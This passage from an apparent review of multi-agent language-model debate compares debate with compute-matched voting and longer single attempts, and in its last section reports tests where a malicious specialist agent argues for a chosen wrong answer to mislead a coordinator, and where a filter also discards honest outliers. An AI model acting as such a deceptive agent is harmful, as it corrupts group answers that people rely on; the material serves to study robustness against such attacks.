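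The "before" scores come from a lone agent that makes one model call, while Self-Anchored Consensus uses 13 calls per agent. The study doesn't test a lone agent with 13 calls, so the 4-point gain on MATH-500 could come from the exchange or from the extra computation. The results also don't include a group without attackers, so the loss on AIME could come from the attacker, the weak agents or the exchange itself. Without that group, the share of the attack-free gain that the method keeps under attack is unknown.

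### Giving the lone agent the same computation

In self-consistency, a lone agent answers a question several times and takes a majority vote. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared this with debate, in which agents read each other's answers and revise their own. The study tested 23 small open-weight models without attackers. In each debate, three copies of a model answered in three rounds, so the lone model gave nine independent answers to match. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

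| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote over nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Academic questions (MMLU) | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Commonsense questions | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| Mean | 80.4 | 84.4 | 84.8 |

Debate scores 4.0 points higher than a single answer but 0.4 points lower than the vote, which uses the same amount of computation. Compared with the vote, honest collaboration therefore has no gain for a robust method to preserve. Teams of different models also scored about 1 point lower than a vote over answers from the same models.

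Even when the number of answers is matched, debate has the advantage of processing more tokens (pieces of text). Both methods generated about the same number, but debate used 3.4 times as many in total because agents reread each other's responses. Debate's score can also be too low because some transcripts exceed the length that the models can read. Correcting this moved debate from a 1.8-point deficit to parity.

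*Think More or Read More?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for such results. When an agent has a fixed token budget, reading its peers' messages leaves fewer tokens for its own reasoning. In the paper's model, voting is therefore at least as accurate as debate unless those messages raise the best accuracy the agent could reach.

A longer single attempt can also serve as a baseline. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a Qwen model with ten times the usual output limit scored 66.7% on difficult academic questions using 619 tokens, while debate scored 60.7% using 17,401. This baseline also needs tuning, because its instruction to work carefully and verify lowered another model's score on hard school mathematics from 24.7% to 18.7%.

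Debate sometimes does better than a single agent with similar resources. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate did slightly better than voting on average. In *RedDebate* (2025), three turns of debate led to fewer safety errors than having one agent criticise and revise its own responses with almost the same token budget.

The right budget also depends on who supplies the computation. If seven people each run one agent in Self-Anchored Consensus, the fair baseline for each person is 13 calls, but if one person runs all seven agents, the fair baseline is 91 calls.

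### When an honest specialist looks like an outlier

An agent cannot learn facts it has never seen by making more attempts. *When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) tested groups of agents on 65 questions, with the evidence for each question divided among specialists. Each specialist sent a coordinator a short statement. In one version, it also sent its key-value cache, the internal state a model builds as it reads. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers and the approximate number of tokens processed.

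| Run | Correct | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One specialist with its own evidence | 20.2 | 449 |
| Majority vote of the specialists | 18.5 | 1,748 |
| One agent with all the evidence | 27.7 | 602 |
| Group that exchanges text | 23.1 | 2,475 |
| Group that shares internal states | 33.8 | 2,279 |

Voting doesn't help here, because most specialists lack the facts they need. Sharing internal states did better than giving one agent all the evidence, but neither lone agent had as much computation as the group, so the study can't show how much of the group's lead comes from the exchange. The 10.8-point difference between the two groups is also uncertain, because the study used only 65 questions and the 95% interval runs from −1.5 to 23.1.

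Brito and Baquero point out that an honest specialist may be an outlier because it saw information the others did not, so a rule such as Krum could discard the most useful contribution. In a separate test of the group that shared internal states, 10 of 21 correct answers depended on a single specialist and became wrong when it was removed.

A filter that reads the specialists' statements has a similar problem. When one specialist per question argued for a chosen wrong answer, the group's accuracy fell from 32.3% to 23.1%, leaving 24% of its gain over a lone specialist. The filter rejected 33 of the 65 malicious statements but also 89 of the 188 honest ones, and accuracy with it fell further, to 20.0%, slightly below that of a lone specialist.
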